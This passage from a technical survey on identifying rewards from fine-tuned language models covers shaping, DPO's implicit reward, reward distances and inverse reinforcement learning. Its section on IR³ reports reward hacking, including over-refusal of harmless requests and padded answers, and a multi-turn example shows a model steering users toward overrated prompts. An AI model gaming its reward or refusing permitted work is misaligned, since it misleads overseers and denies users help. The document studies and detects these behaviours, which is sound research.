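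The discount factors in the two settings must also differ enough to give a reliable estimate of V. An error of 0.01 in the difference between the two measurements becomes an error of 0.02 in V when the discount factors are 1 and 0.5, but an error of 1 when they are 1 and 0.99.

For text, if the model can stop after any token and finished responses have no further value, the optimal policies under two discount factors determine all token rewards except for a common shift in the rewards of the first token. This is the prompt-only shift again, and changing the discount factor cannot remove it because the model never returns to the bare prompt. Adding a constant to every token's reward, however, can change the optimal policy, because longer responses receive the constant more times.

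Cao and colleagues show that a single environment can be enough to identify the reward if the task has a deadline and the reward doesn't change over time, because the policy's behaviour as the deadline approaches shows how much future reward affects its choices. But there must be some fixed number of steps in which every state can be reached from the start. Text doesn't meet this condition, since a model can reach a three-token prefix only after exactly three steps.

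### Many token rewards for one response reward

In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The next state is that text plus the chosen token, so transitions are deterministic. Developers normally set γ = 1. A policy's probability for a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the token penalties add up to the penalty on the whole response.

A reward model usually scores only the finished response, and reinforcement learning then assigns the score to the last token. Splitting the score among the tokens in any other way gives the same total and so the same optimal policy. Every such split is a case of potential shaping. Given two token-level rewards with equal totals, let Φ of a prefix be the sum of their differences over its tokens. Φ is well defined because only one path leads to each prefix, and it is zero for finished responses because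 the totals are equal.

The table gives four token-level rewards for the running example.

| Source of the rewards | Rewards of u, v, b, c | Totals for A, B, C | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the last token | (1, 0, 0, −2) | (1, 0, −2) | (0.806, 0.178, 0.016) |
| Shaping with Φ = −3 after v | (1, −3, 3, 1) | (1, 0, −2) | (0.806, 0.178, 0.016) |
| Log ratios of the optimal policy | (0.478, −0.947, 0.424, −1.576) | (0.478, −0.522, −2.522) | (0.806, 0.178, 0.016) |
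| Bonus of 3 after v | (1, 0, 3, 1) | (1, 3, 1) | (0.171, 0.760, 0.069) |

Comparisons of whole responses cannot distinguish the first three rows either, since Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences between totals. Comparing fragments of responses could in principle distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues prove that if annotators compare fragments of any length and judge them by the rewards they contain, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. For example, an annotator choosing between an empty fragment and the token b after v would choose b half the time under the first row and 95 per cent of the time under the second.

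Kim and colleagues doubt that people judge fragments this way. They argue that someone who reads half a proof imagines how it will continue and compares it with what the writer could have done instead. If annotators judged b by Q − V, which shaping doesn't alter, they would choose it 60 per cent of the time under all of the first three rows. Even unlimited comparisons of fragments would then not reveal how the reward is split. The argument is plausible, but the paper's mathematics experiments don't test it, because the preference labels came from checking final answers, not from people. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the paper's method scored 80.5 per cent on the GSM8K benchmark, against 77.3 for DPO and 79.7 for KTO, which doesn't use this account of judgement.

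### The log ratio as an advantage

The third row of the table is the token-level version of the implicit reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, rearrange the soft Bellman equations for text into

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Q − V is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the state's overall value. The middle expression is the reward plus a shaping term with V as the potential, so the log ratios belong to the same equivalence class as the reward used in training. Each class contains exactly one reward of this form, the one for which V is zero everywhere.

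In the example, v has a log ratio of −0.947 although its own reward is 0, because it leads to worse responses than u does. The log ratio of b is positive, although its own reward is also 0, because the alternative is c. A token's log ratio therefore combines its immediate reward with a forecast, so treating it as a measure of the token alone would be misleading for both v and b.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO, which is trained only on preferences between whole responses, learns sensible values for individual tokens. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries and examined a post by someone who had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars and was offered 38,000. In a correct summary of the post, they changed the offer to 250,000 and the job from entry level to management. The altered tokens stood out in the log ratios, which changed little elsewhere.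 This is a qualitative illustration, and the paper calls for larger studies. The data contained no token-level rewards, so there was no true split of the reward across tokens for the model to recover.

The paper also observes that any language model is optimal for some token-level reward. The model's logits (the raw scores it turns into probabilities), multiplied by β, are the Q-values of that reward once we add β log π_ref to it. Adding the same number to every logit at a prefix leaves the probabilities unchanged, and this free number is the potential Φ at that prefix. This holds even for an untrained model, so it isn't evidence that a model pursues any particular goal.

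### Shifts at each prefix

*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) uses a different equivalence class. It gives each prefix its own reward r*(x, y_≤i), where y_≤i is the response up to token i, and treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ by any function f(x, y_<i) of the prompt and earlier tokens. Adding this function, which is the state-dependent bonus from the start of this section, preserves the optimal policy if each token is a separate single-step problem, but not if the policy maximises the total reward across tokens.

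The two classes therefore lead to different answers. If we start from the first row of the table and treat each token separately, we get the policy (0.731, 0.247, 0.022). The log-ratio reward in the prefix-wise class then has a gap of 0.58 between responses A and B, compared with 1 for the original reward. In the shaping class, the gap stays at 1.

An autoregressive model, which generates one token at a time, can represent any whole-response reward, because any distribution over responses factorises into token probabilities. The same conclusion has been argued from a proof that each prefix-wise class contains exactly one reward in log-ratio form. That argument works only if the split of the reward among tokens is already the advantage, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, because a shift within the prefix-wise class can change a response's total reward.

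Their training method, ADPO, compares two responses segment by segment and multiplies the preference probabilities. The loss becomes

L = −E[Σ_i log σ(β log ρ_i(y_w) − β log ρ_i(y_l))],

where ρ_i is the density ratio of segment i given the preceding text. DPO has the sum inside the logarithm. A prefix-wise shift cancels in this comparison only while the two responses are identical up to that point. After they diverge, f takes different values for the two, so the preference model is not invariant to the class that the derivation uses.

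ADPO did better than DPO in the reported tests. With 256 segments, it raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 64.4 to 68.1 per cent, and three other models also improved. Part of the difference may come from the strength of the penalty. If annotators prefer one response with log-odds g, DPO fits a total implicit reward gap of g, whereas ADPO fits a gap of g for every differing segment. With m such segments, an ideal fit has a total gap of mg, which is what DPO would produce with β divided by m. Testing DPO with a smaller β as well would show how much the segments themselves contribute.

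### Conversations with several turns

In a conversation, the model's reply influences what the user writes next. If the objective covers the whole conversation, later prompts are therefore states that the policy can influence, and a reward shift that depends only on a later prompt can change the optimal policy.

Suppose the model chooses between two replies that π_ref makes equally likely, and the second is better by 1 point. The user next asks a coding question 80 per cent of the time after the first reply and 20 per cent of the time after the second. The next turn is otherwise worth the same in every case. With β = γ = 1, the optimal policy gives the better reply 73 per cent of the time. If the reward model scores every answer to a coding question 3 points too high, the first reply gains an expected 2.4 points and the second gains 0.6. The optimal policy then gives the better reply 31 per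 cent of the time. Comparing answers to the same prompt would never reveal this error.

Developers can avoid the problem by treating each turn as a separate single-step task, with the conversation so far as the prompt, as RLHF usually does. The model then has no incentive to steer users towards overrated prompts, but it also has no incentive to ask a clarifying question that would improve a later answer.

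User messages also break the exact link between log ratios and rewards. For text without interruptions, the log ratios of a response add up to its total reward minus V at the prompt, and DPO relies on V cancelling between two responses. When transitions are random, the sum over a conversation is

β Σ_t log(π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)) = Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) − V(s₀) − Σ_t (V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})]),

where each expectation is over what the user might have written. The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better the user's messages were for the model than expected. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive this correction for general sequential problems and show that it averages to zero over the randomness of the environment, but not over a finite dataset. Applied unchanged to pairs of whole conversations, the DPO loss would credit the model's replies with good luck in the winning conversation.

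The identifiability theorem still applies, but the observer now needs to know how users respond. The recovered reward may also lead to the wrong policy for a different group of users, because potential shaping subtracts the expected potential of the next state, and an expectation calculated for one group may be wrong for another. Observing optimal policies for two groups whose responses differ enough would narrow the class of possible rewards, as two environments do.

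### EPIC and STARC distances

Since rewards with very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour, subtracting one from the other says little about how much they disagree. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance that removes shaping first. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give its first step as

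C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + E[γr(s',A,S') − r(s,A,S') − γr(S,A,S')],

where the evaluator draws the states S and S' and the action A independently from fixed distributions, with the same distribution for S and S'. If r contains a shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the first two averages cancel Φ(s') and Φ(s), and the third removes the constant that remains. All rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same canonical form.

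The second step computes the correlation c between the two canonical forms across transitions and converts it into a distance, √((1 − c)/2). The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant does not change the correlation, so it does not change the EPIC distance.

EPIC's averages pair states at random, and most of the resulting transitions may be impossible. In Nyanhongo and colleagues' example of a 10 × 10 grid, at least 10,000 transitions are conceivable, but an agent moving one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC therefore relies on learned rewards outside their training distribution, where they are inaccurate. Text is an extreme case, because two randomly chosen prefixes almost never differ by exactly one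 added token.

*STARC* (2023) proposes a family of distances between rewards that take account of the environment. A STARC distance puts both rewards into a canonical form, divides each by its size and measures the difference. One version of the canonical form is the advantage under a fixed policy, which shaping doesn't change. The paper proves that a small STARC distance guarantees a small loss from optimising one reward when the other is correct, relative to the range between the best and worst policies. It also proves that no distance built like EPIC gives this guarantee. The EPIC paper does prove a bound on the loss, but not relative to that range. According to Nyanhongo and colleagues, the best STARC distances correlate only marginally better with the worst-case loss in experiments, and they take more computation because they require value functions.

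The EPIC and STARC distances both discard scale, which is right for unpenalised problems. At a fixed β, however, rescaling the reward makes the optimal policy more or less random, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes for sequential problems. Both distances therefore assign zero distance to some pairs of rewards that lead to different policies.

The error can be large. For a single prompt, EPIC reduces to subtracting the mean reward and computing a correlation. If the intended reward is (1, 0, −2), the reward (0.01, 0, −0.02) is at distance 0, but training on it with β = 1 barely moves the policy from the reference, and the shortfall is 0.41 of a possible 0.42. The reward (1, 0.9, −2) is at distance 0.15 if all three responses count equally, but its shortfall is only 0.08, so a developer who chose the reward with the smaller distance would get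 a much worse policy.

If the developer adjusts β to reach a target KL divergence, the reward's scale doesn't matter, so a distance between rewards should discard it. For a fixed β, a suitable distance would remove shaping but keep scale. One way is to compare the two optimal policies' log ratios to the reference policy, since these agree at every reachable state exactly when the policies do.

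## Recovering a reward from a fine-tuned model

Anyone with both a fine-tuned model and its reference can calculate the implicit reward of any response, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). In the running example, with π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and β = 1, the policy (0.806, 0.178, 0.016) gives the rewards (1, 0, −2) up to a shift. But every policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, so the calculation gives an answer even when it fails to recover the training reward. The result is evidence about the training reward only if certain assumptions about training are true.

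### What the log-ratio formula assumes

The formula recovers the training reward, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, if the observer knows π_ref, β and the form of the penalty, if π_ref gives every response positive probability, and if training reached the optimum.

We saw that an observer who doesn't know β loses only the scale of the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) leaves the scale undetermined and measures rewards in units of the penalty coefficient. Those units are enough for some predictions. For instance, the observer can work out that halving β would change the policy to (0.924, 0.075, 0.001), whatever the value of β.

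An observer who doesn't know the reference can learn almost nothing about the reward from the fine-tuned policy π, because for any reward r, a reference proportional to π exp(−r/β) would make π optimal. For example, the policy (0.806, 0.178, 0.016) is optimal even for the reversed rewards (−1, 0, 2) if the reference was (0.924, 0.075, 0.001). A published pretrained model is a poor substitute for the true reference, because the log ratio then includes the effect of the initial fine-tuning on example answers. Two models trained from the same unknown reference with the same β are more useful, since β log(π₁/π₂) gives the difference between their rewards up to a shift.

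The reference model can also change during training. *EMA Policy Gradient* replaces the fixed reference with a running average of the policy's own weights. In a simpler scheme, a developer trains to the optimum, makes the result the new reference and trains to the optimum again on the same reward. This doubles the log ratio to the original model, so an observer who doesn't know about the second round would infer a reward of (2, 0, −4).

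The policy also carries no information about the rewards of responses to which π_ref assigns zero probability. Top-p sampling, which experimenters often use, can cause a similar problem. It discards the least likely tokens at each step, so the samples come from a truncated distribution that excludes many responses the full model could produce.

### Converting a reward from one penalty to another

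When the penalty is smooth and the optimal policy uses every response, the reward is r = λ + βf'(ρ), where λ depends only on the prompt. Suppose that training on r₁ with penalty f₁ produced the density ratios ρ, so that ρ = (f₁')⁻¹((r₁ − λ₁)/β). For a convex penalty f₂, the same policy is optimal for the reward λ₂ + βf₂'(ρ). Substituting for ρ gives the general conversion in *EMA Policy Gradient*:

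r₂ = λ₂ + β f₂'((f₁')⁻¹((r₁ − λ₁)/β)).

To convert from reverse to forward KL, we set the two formulas for the density ratio equal, exp(r/β)/Z = β/(λ − r_fwd), and solve:

r_fwd = λ − βZ exp(−r/β).

In the running example Z is 1.686, so Z exp(−r) is 0.620 for A, 1.686 for B and 12.459 for C. Choosing λ = 1.686 sets B's reward to zero and gives A a reward of 1.07 and C a reward of −10.77. The table shows the rewards an observer would infer from the same policy under five penalties, with β = 1 and B's reward set to zero.

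| Assumed penalty | Inferred rewards of A, B, C |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL | (1, 0, −2) |
| Forward KL | (1.07, 0, −10.77) |
| Jensen-Shannon | (0.51, 0, −1.61) |
| Mixed chi-squared | (2.02, 0, −2.51) |
| Chi-squared | (2.04, 0, −1.03) |

Each row fits the policy perfectly, so the reward and the developer's penalty are not jointly identifiable from the policy alone.

The ranking is the same in every row because f' is increasing for all five penalties. *EMA Policy Gradient* proves that the conversion from reverse to forward KL is increasing and concave, so it stretches the gaps between bad responses more than those between good ones. How much it stretches them depends on Z, which varies between prompts, so no single function of the reward converts it correctly for every prompt.

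A second policy trained on the same reward with a different β can show that the assumed penalty is wrong. With β = 2, reverse KL training gives (0.688, 0.250, 0.061). If the penalty is assumed to be reverse KL, both policies imply that the reward gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. If it is assumed to be forward KL, the first policy implies a ratio of about 10 and the second about 4.4. An observer could therefore reject forward KL without knowing either value of β.

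### What a "KL penalty" means in GRPO

A developer's statement that training used a KL penalty may not identify which penalty was applied. GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, has a penalty term that estimates the reverse KL divergence. According to *EMA Policy Gradient*, this estimate has the correct average value, but its gradient, which training uses to update the policy, is that of the forward KL divergence.

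Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive the policies at which this training settles, ignoring GRPO's clipping of large updates. (They call the penalty "reverse KL", the opposite of the usage here.) Let a(y) be a response's expected score in a group whose other members come from the policy, and ā the average of a(y) under the policy. They show that each response in use satisfies

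ρ(y) = 1/(1 − (a(y) − ā)/β).

This is the forward KL solution with the normalised score in place of the reward. With very large groups, the normalisation also removes the scale of the rewards at each prompt. Multiplying them all by a positive number has no effect, so an observer can't recover their scale even if β is known.

With groups of two and fixed rewards, the policy depends only on the ranking of the rewards. In the running example at β = 1, the policy is (0.707, 0.187, 0.106). The reverse KL formula gives (0.82, 0, −0.17), which suggests that C is almost as good as B. The forward KL formula gives (0.89, 0, −0.29). The forward KL values are differences in how much more often each response wins than loses against the policy's own responses, and they don't reveal the sizes of the reward gaps.

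The recovered reward also depends on whether the developer penalises whole responses or individual tokens. In the token-level version that *EMA Policy Gradient* recommends for reasoning models, each token's update includes its own log ratio but not those of later tokens. Suppose, as before, that A is a single token while B and C share a first token. With an exact reverse KL penalty on each token, the policy becomes (0.762, 0.218, 0.020). An observer who applied the whole-response formula would infer a reward gap of 0.74 between A and B instead of 1.

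### Conclusions that survive the ambiguity

Some questions have the same answer for every reward in the equivalence class. van der Laan and colleagues prove that differences in policy value are among them, where a policy's value is its expected total reward. They work with an entropy bonus, for which the log of the observed policy can stand in for the unknown reward. With a reverse KL penalty, the log ratio takes its place. If r̂ is the implicit reward and μ₁ and μ₂ are any two policies, then

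value of μ₁ under r̂ − value of μ₂ under r̂ = value of μ₁ under r − value of μ₂ under r.

The recovered reward differs from the training reward by potential shaping, which shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so the difference in value between any two policies is the same under both rewards. An auditor could therefore compare two new policies by the training reward without knowing that reward exactly.

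The theorem requires the same discount factor and the same environment as in training. The table compares the policy that always answers A with the one that always answers C, using three token-level rewards that share an optimal policy at γ = 1.

| Token-level reward | Value difference at γ = 1 | Value difference at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the last token | 3 | 2 |
| Shaping with Φ = −3 after the first token of B and C | 3 | 3.5 |
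| Log ratios of the optimal policy | 3 | 2.21 |

An observer can also predict what training would produce if some actions were unavailable. If the developer prohibited A, for example, the optimal policy would choose B 92 per cent of the time and C 8 per cent. Van der Laan and colleagues prove this more generally for sequential problems, again with the original environment and discount factor.

Inferring rewards with the wrong penalty gives the wrong value differences. For example, under the rewards inferred with reverse KL, answering A half the time and C half the time is worse than always answering B by 0.5, but under those inferred with chi-squared, it is better by 0.51. An observer who is unsure of the penalty can therefore trust the ranking of individual responses, but not the ranking of policies that mix them.

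When a question requires one particular reward, van der Laan and colleagues show that fixing the average reward at each state under a chosen policy is enough to select it. An auditor who has observed rewards for actions drawn from that policy can use their averages to set these values. The paper also provides confidence intervals, under conditions that include a positive lower bound on the probability of every action. Language models give most tokens extremely small probabilities, so these intervals would probably be unreliable for text.

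### Early attempts on language models

In 2024, researchers began auditing language models with inverse reinforcement learning. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. To recover that reward, they trained a linear layer on a frozen model's internal representation to score non-toxic text above toxic text. They used 1,500 sentences for training and 500 for testing.

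The recovered rewards classified 84 per cent of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues then used them to fine-tune the models again. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the smaller model's toxicity rate was 12.4 per cent before reinforcement learning, 6.7 per cent after training on the original reward and 6.2 per cent after training on the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7, 22.2 and 22.3 per cent. The larger model is a weak test of the recovered reward, since training on the original reward hardly changed its toxicity rate.

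The derivation pairs outputs of the fine-tuned model with outputs of the original model. The main experiment, however, seems to have trained on sentences from a dataset already labelled toxic or non-toxic, using them in place of the outputs of a perfectly trained model. If so, the accuracy mostly shows that a linear layer can learn toxicity from labels, which is easier than recovering a reward from a policy.

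Joselowitz and colleagues also saved the reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of the saved versions classified sentences about equally well but gave them very different scores. The paper presents this variety as a strength, because each version might represent a different human preference. But all the versions came from the same data, so their differences are not evidence that people disagree. Part of the variation probably comes from the loss. As written in the paper, it has no minimum when a reward separates the pairs well, because multiplying such a reward by a larger number always lowers the loss. The size of the scores therefore depends on when training stops.

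### Learning the log ratio from samples

A better-founded method uses samples to estimate the log ratio itself. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, mix one response from the fine-tuned model with K responses from the reference and train a network to find the fine-tuned model's response. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is y_i is

ρ(y_i)/Σ_j ρ(y_j) = exp(r(x,y_i)/β)/Σ_j exp(r(x,y_j)/β).

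The normaliser Z(x) and the reference probabilities cancel, so the network can learn r/β, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, without access to either model's probabilities. If the two responses in the running example are A and C, A comes from the fine-tuned model 95 per cent of the time. Annotators prefer A to C at the same rate, so pairs of model outputs provide the same information as Bradley-Terry comparisons with reward r/β.

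In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used the pairwise version of this model to estimate a range of plausible rewards instead of one. They gave each weight in a linear reward a normal prior distribution and updated it over five rounds of data from models fine-tuned to avoid toxic text. They measured ambiguity by the log determinant of the weights' covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution narrows. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it was −196 after single-round inference and −897 after sequential inference.

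Bou and colleagues interpret the narrowing as a reduction in non-identifiability, but their approximation can narrow even where the data contain no information, because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose the data determine only the sum of two weights, each with a prior variance of 1. After 99 measurements of the sum with unit noise, the exact posterior variance of the difference between the weights is still 2, but the approximation gives 0.02. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether data arrive together or in rounds, so the advantage of sequential inference must come from additional data or from the approximation.

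The retraining experiment is more convincing. A model trained on the average reward from the first round wrote repetitive text and avoided toxic words by drifting off topic. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original reward, without this failure. The first-round reward was therefore wrong in ways that mattered for training, although the experiment doesn't show how much of the error came from missing information and how much from noise.

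Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, concentrate on pairs that the recovered reward misclassifies or scores almost equally, and report that the resulting rewards work better for retraining. However, even the true reward should misclassify some pairs. When the two models give A and B in the running example, B comes from the fine-tuned model 27 per cent of the time. Doubling the weight of these misclassified pairs would reduce the estimated reward gap from 1 to 0.31, so a method that emphasises failures needs to correct for the added weight if it uses score differences to estimate reward gaps.

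### How closely IR³ reconstructs known rewards

Beigi and colleagues tested their method on five existing reward models so they could compare each reconstruction with the reward used in training. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each reward, collected 50,000 contrastive pairs, and trained a reward network with 98 million parameters. They used four reference responses for each response from the fine-tuned model and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

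The rank correlation between the reconstructed and original rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. The two rewards agreed on 84 to 88 per cent of pairs. Beigi and colleagues then used the reconstructed rewards to train new policies, starting from the reference policy. The table compares one of these policies with copies of the fine-tuned model made in other ways. The win rate is based on GPT-4's comparisons of each copy's responses with the fine-tuned model's.

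| Policy | KL divergence from the fine-tuned model | Original reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation of the fine-tuned model | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Trained on the reconstructed reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO, preferring fine-tuned responses | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

Training on the reconstructed reward recovered 94 per cent of the increase in the original reward but removed only about half of the divergence. The new policy therefore earns almost the same reward but has a noticeably different distribution of responses.

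The divergences are probably averages per token, because they are too small to be totals for whole responses. If 0.046 were the KL divergence over whole responses, Pinsker's inequality would limit the difference between the two models' probabilities for any set of responses to about 15 percentage points. The reference would then have to win at least 35 per cent of comparisons, rather than 18. A per-token divergence of 0.024 adds up to about 2.4 over a 100-token response, which is a large difference between distributions.

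The paper's training formula also omits β, so the network learns r/β. If the original fixed β were used with that reward, the reward would be too large by a factor of 1/β. The error does not change the optimum if the developer adjusts β to reach a target KL divergence, as the paper describes for its later training runs.

### Whether the tests respect the equivalence class

A good test of a recovered reward should be unaffected by reward shifts that depend only on the prompt, since no method that recovers the reward from a fine-tuned model can determine them. If β is fixed, the test should also detect changes to the reward that alter the optimal policy, including changes of scale.

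| Test | Ignores prompt-only shifts | Detects a change of scale | Detects other changes that keep the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying text from many prompts | No | No | No |
| Ranking responses to the same prompt | Yes | No | No |
| Rank correlation across prompts | No | No | No |
| Ordinary correlation across prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Divergence after retraining at fixed β | Yes | Yes | Yes |

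A correlation across prompts can even be negative for a perfect reconstruction. In the pooled selection example, where A and B had rewards of 1 and 0 and D and E had rewards of 3 and 2, subtracting 4 from the rewards of D and E gives a correlation of −0.6 with the original rewards. The high correlations in IR³ suggest either that the network generalised well across prompts or that Beigi and colleagues calculated them within prompts. Subtracting each prompt's mean before calculating the correlation would remove the uncertainty.

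Accuracy has a different problem when the task is to identify which model wrote a response, because even the true reward may fall well short of 100 per cent. In the running example, it identifies the fine-tuned model's response only 67 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, because both models often give the same answer. Bou and colleagues report an accuracy of about 73 per cent in an experiment on helpfulness, but this is hard to interpret without knowing the highest accuracy possible. They also compare predicted probabilities with actual frequencies, which is more informative.

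Divergence after retraining satisfies all three requirements, but it can't show whether the assumed penalty is correct. An observer who assumes reverse KL, calculates the implicit reward and retrains perfectly under reverse KL will always reproduce the original policy, even if the developer used forward KL. Retraining only tests how well the reward fits the policy. To test whether the recovered reward is the right one, the observer has to compare it with the known training reward, as in the controlled experiments of IR³.

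### Using a recovered reward to find reward hacking

IR³ is designed to detect reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward model. A recovered reward includes both those errors and whatever the developer intended, so separating them requires outside information. Beigi and colleagues use 100 to 500 examples that people have identified as hacked.

A sparse autoencoder first breaks the reward into parts by representing the reward network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Because the reward network's last layer is linear, each feature adds a definite amount to the score. A feature is flagged if its average contribution on the hacked examples is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual average. For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, the flagged features included repetition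 and unnecessary caveats.

The total contribution of the flagged features separated hacked responses from others with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simple heuristics and the original reward scored between 0.58 and 0.79. Penalising the flagged features in further training lowered the refusal rate for harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while the rate for harmful requests rose from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent.

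The flagging step can flag different features for rewards in the same equivalence class. Beigi and colleagues prove that their loss leaves a prompt-only shift undetermined, and argue that attributions based on how the reward changes with the response are still unique. But their score for each feature uses its whole contribution, including any part that depends only on the prompt. If the hacked examples are mostly refusals of alarming but harmless questions, a feature that represents alarming questions could be flagged even if it doesn't affect the policy's responses. Subtracting each feature's average contribution over several responses to the same prompt would remove the prompt-only part. The improvement after retraining suggests that many of the flagged features did affect responses, but it doesn't show that all of them did.

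### Policies that stop short of the optimum

The most serious objection to reading rewards from policies is that real training doesn't reach the optimum. For an unfinished policy π, the implicit reward differs from the true one by

β log(π(y|x)/π*(y|x)),

up to a prompt-only shift. The shortfall in the training objective is the average of this quantity under π. The average gives rare responses little weight, so a policy can score almost perfectly and still give badly wrong rewards for them.

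Suppose training lowers C's probability to 0.0001, instead of the optimal 0.016, and leaves the ratio of A to B at its optimal value. The objective is then only 0.016 below its maximum. Training could raise it by 0.42 in total, so the policy has achieved 96 per cent of the possible improvement. But the implicit reward of C relative to B is now −7.1, while its true value is −2.

When training stops early, the kind of error left in the inferred reward depends on the path training took. If all the log ratios moved towards their final values at the same rate, the inferred gaps would shrink by a common factor, and the observer would lose only the scale. Ordinary policy gradients move them at different rates. When a policy has a separate adjustable score for each response, the gradient for that score is proportional to the response's probability, so two responses with a one-in-a-million chance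 may keep almost the same log ratio throughout training, even if one is much better. A neural network shares parameters between responses, so it can generalise to rare ones, but their log ratios then reflect this generalisation as well as the reward.

One response is to report a range of rewards. Lazzati and Metelli describe the set of rewards under which an observed policy falls short of the optimum by at most t. With a reverse KL penalty, this set contains every reward whose optimal policy π_r satisfies β KL(π, π_r) ≤ t. If the observed policy is (0.806, 0.178, 0.016) and t is 0.05, A's reward could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 1.88, and C's from −6.1 to −0.2, in each case with the other two rewards fixed at their inferred values. Choosing t requires independent evidence about the training run, because any policy is optimal for some reward and so is consistent with a shortfall of zero.

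## Rescaling, calibrating and debiasing a reward before training

Developers rarely train on a reward model's raw scores. They subtract averages, cap extreme values, divide by standard deviations, convert scores to ranks, or remove the apparent effect of length. Under a reverse KL penalty, an edit preserves the optimal policy only if it amounts to adding a term that depends only on the prompt, multiplying the reward and the penalty coefficient β by the same positive factor, or both.

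### Subtracting a baseline

Subtracting each prompt's average reward can spoil a filter that pools responses across prompts, but it doesn't change the optimal policy in KL-regularised training, because it shifts the rewards of all responses to a prompt equally. Developers do it to reduce noise. A policy gradient algorithm samples a response and multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by its reward, so a large constant in the reward adds large terms to the updates that cancel only on average.

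Suppose the policy in the running example has a separate adjustable score for each response and starts at π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). With rewards of (1, 0, −2), the single-sample estimate of the gradient for A's score has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.35. Adding 100 to every reward leaves the mean at 0.45 but raises the standard deviation to 50, so matching the original precision takes about 20,000 times as many samples. Subtracting the average reward from each reward removes the extra noise.

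The baseline must not depend on the response whose reward it adjusts. GRPO violates this slightly by subtracting the average reward of a group of G responses that includes the response itself. Vojnovic and Yun show that this multiplies the reward part of the objective by 1 − 1/G. If the penalty stays the same, this effectively doubles β for groups of two and raises it by about 7 per cent for groups of 16.

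### Caps and thresholds

A cap of 4 doesn't change the rewards (1, 0, −2) but turns the equivalent rewards (6, 5, 3) into (4, 4, 3). With β = 1, the optimal policy for the capped rewards is (0.572, 0.343, 0.084) instead of (0.806, 0.178, 0.016). Comparisons don't determine the level of a reward model's scores, so the effect of a fixed cap depends on an arbitrary constant. Subtracting the average reward under π_ref before capping removes this dependence by giving both reward models the same rewards, (0.9, −0.1, −2.1). The cap still changes the target wherever it lowers a reward, but equivalent reward models remain equivalent.

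Some developers deliberately replace a reward with one outside its equivalence class. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that training on a user's true reward serves the user badly when the reference policy is strongly biased. In their example, π_ref gives a politically slanted answer 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2 respectively. With β = 1, training on these rewards raises the neutral answer's probability to only 23 per cent, while rewards of 0 and 3 would raise it to 69 per cent. The new rewards are the original ones multiplied by 3, minus 3, so keeping the original rewards and dividing β by 3 would have the same effect.

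Their general result also covers changes to the reward that are not equivalent to changing β. They look for the reward between 0 and B that leads to the highest expected true reward after training. They prove that this reward gives B to every response whose true reward is above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold at each prompt equals the expected true reward of the resulting policy. In the running example with B = 3 and β = 1, the best reward is (3, 0, 0), which gives the policy (0.953, 0.028, 0.019). Its expected true reward is 0.915, compared with 0.774 when training on the original reward.

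However, the threshold reward also increases the KL divergence from π_ref, from 0.25 to 0.50. Doubling the original reward gives an expected true reward of 0.922 with a divergence of only 0.46. In general, at any given KL divergence, no policy has a higher expected true reward than one trained on the true reward with a suitable β. The threshold is best only if the developer needs to limit the range of the reward, which Wang, Lin and colleagues justify as protection against reward hacking. The threshold also discards distinctions among the responses on each side, so B and C keep the same odds relative to each other as under π_ref, even though C is much worse.

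### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

For each sampled response, GRPO calculates an advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group),

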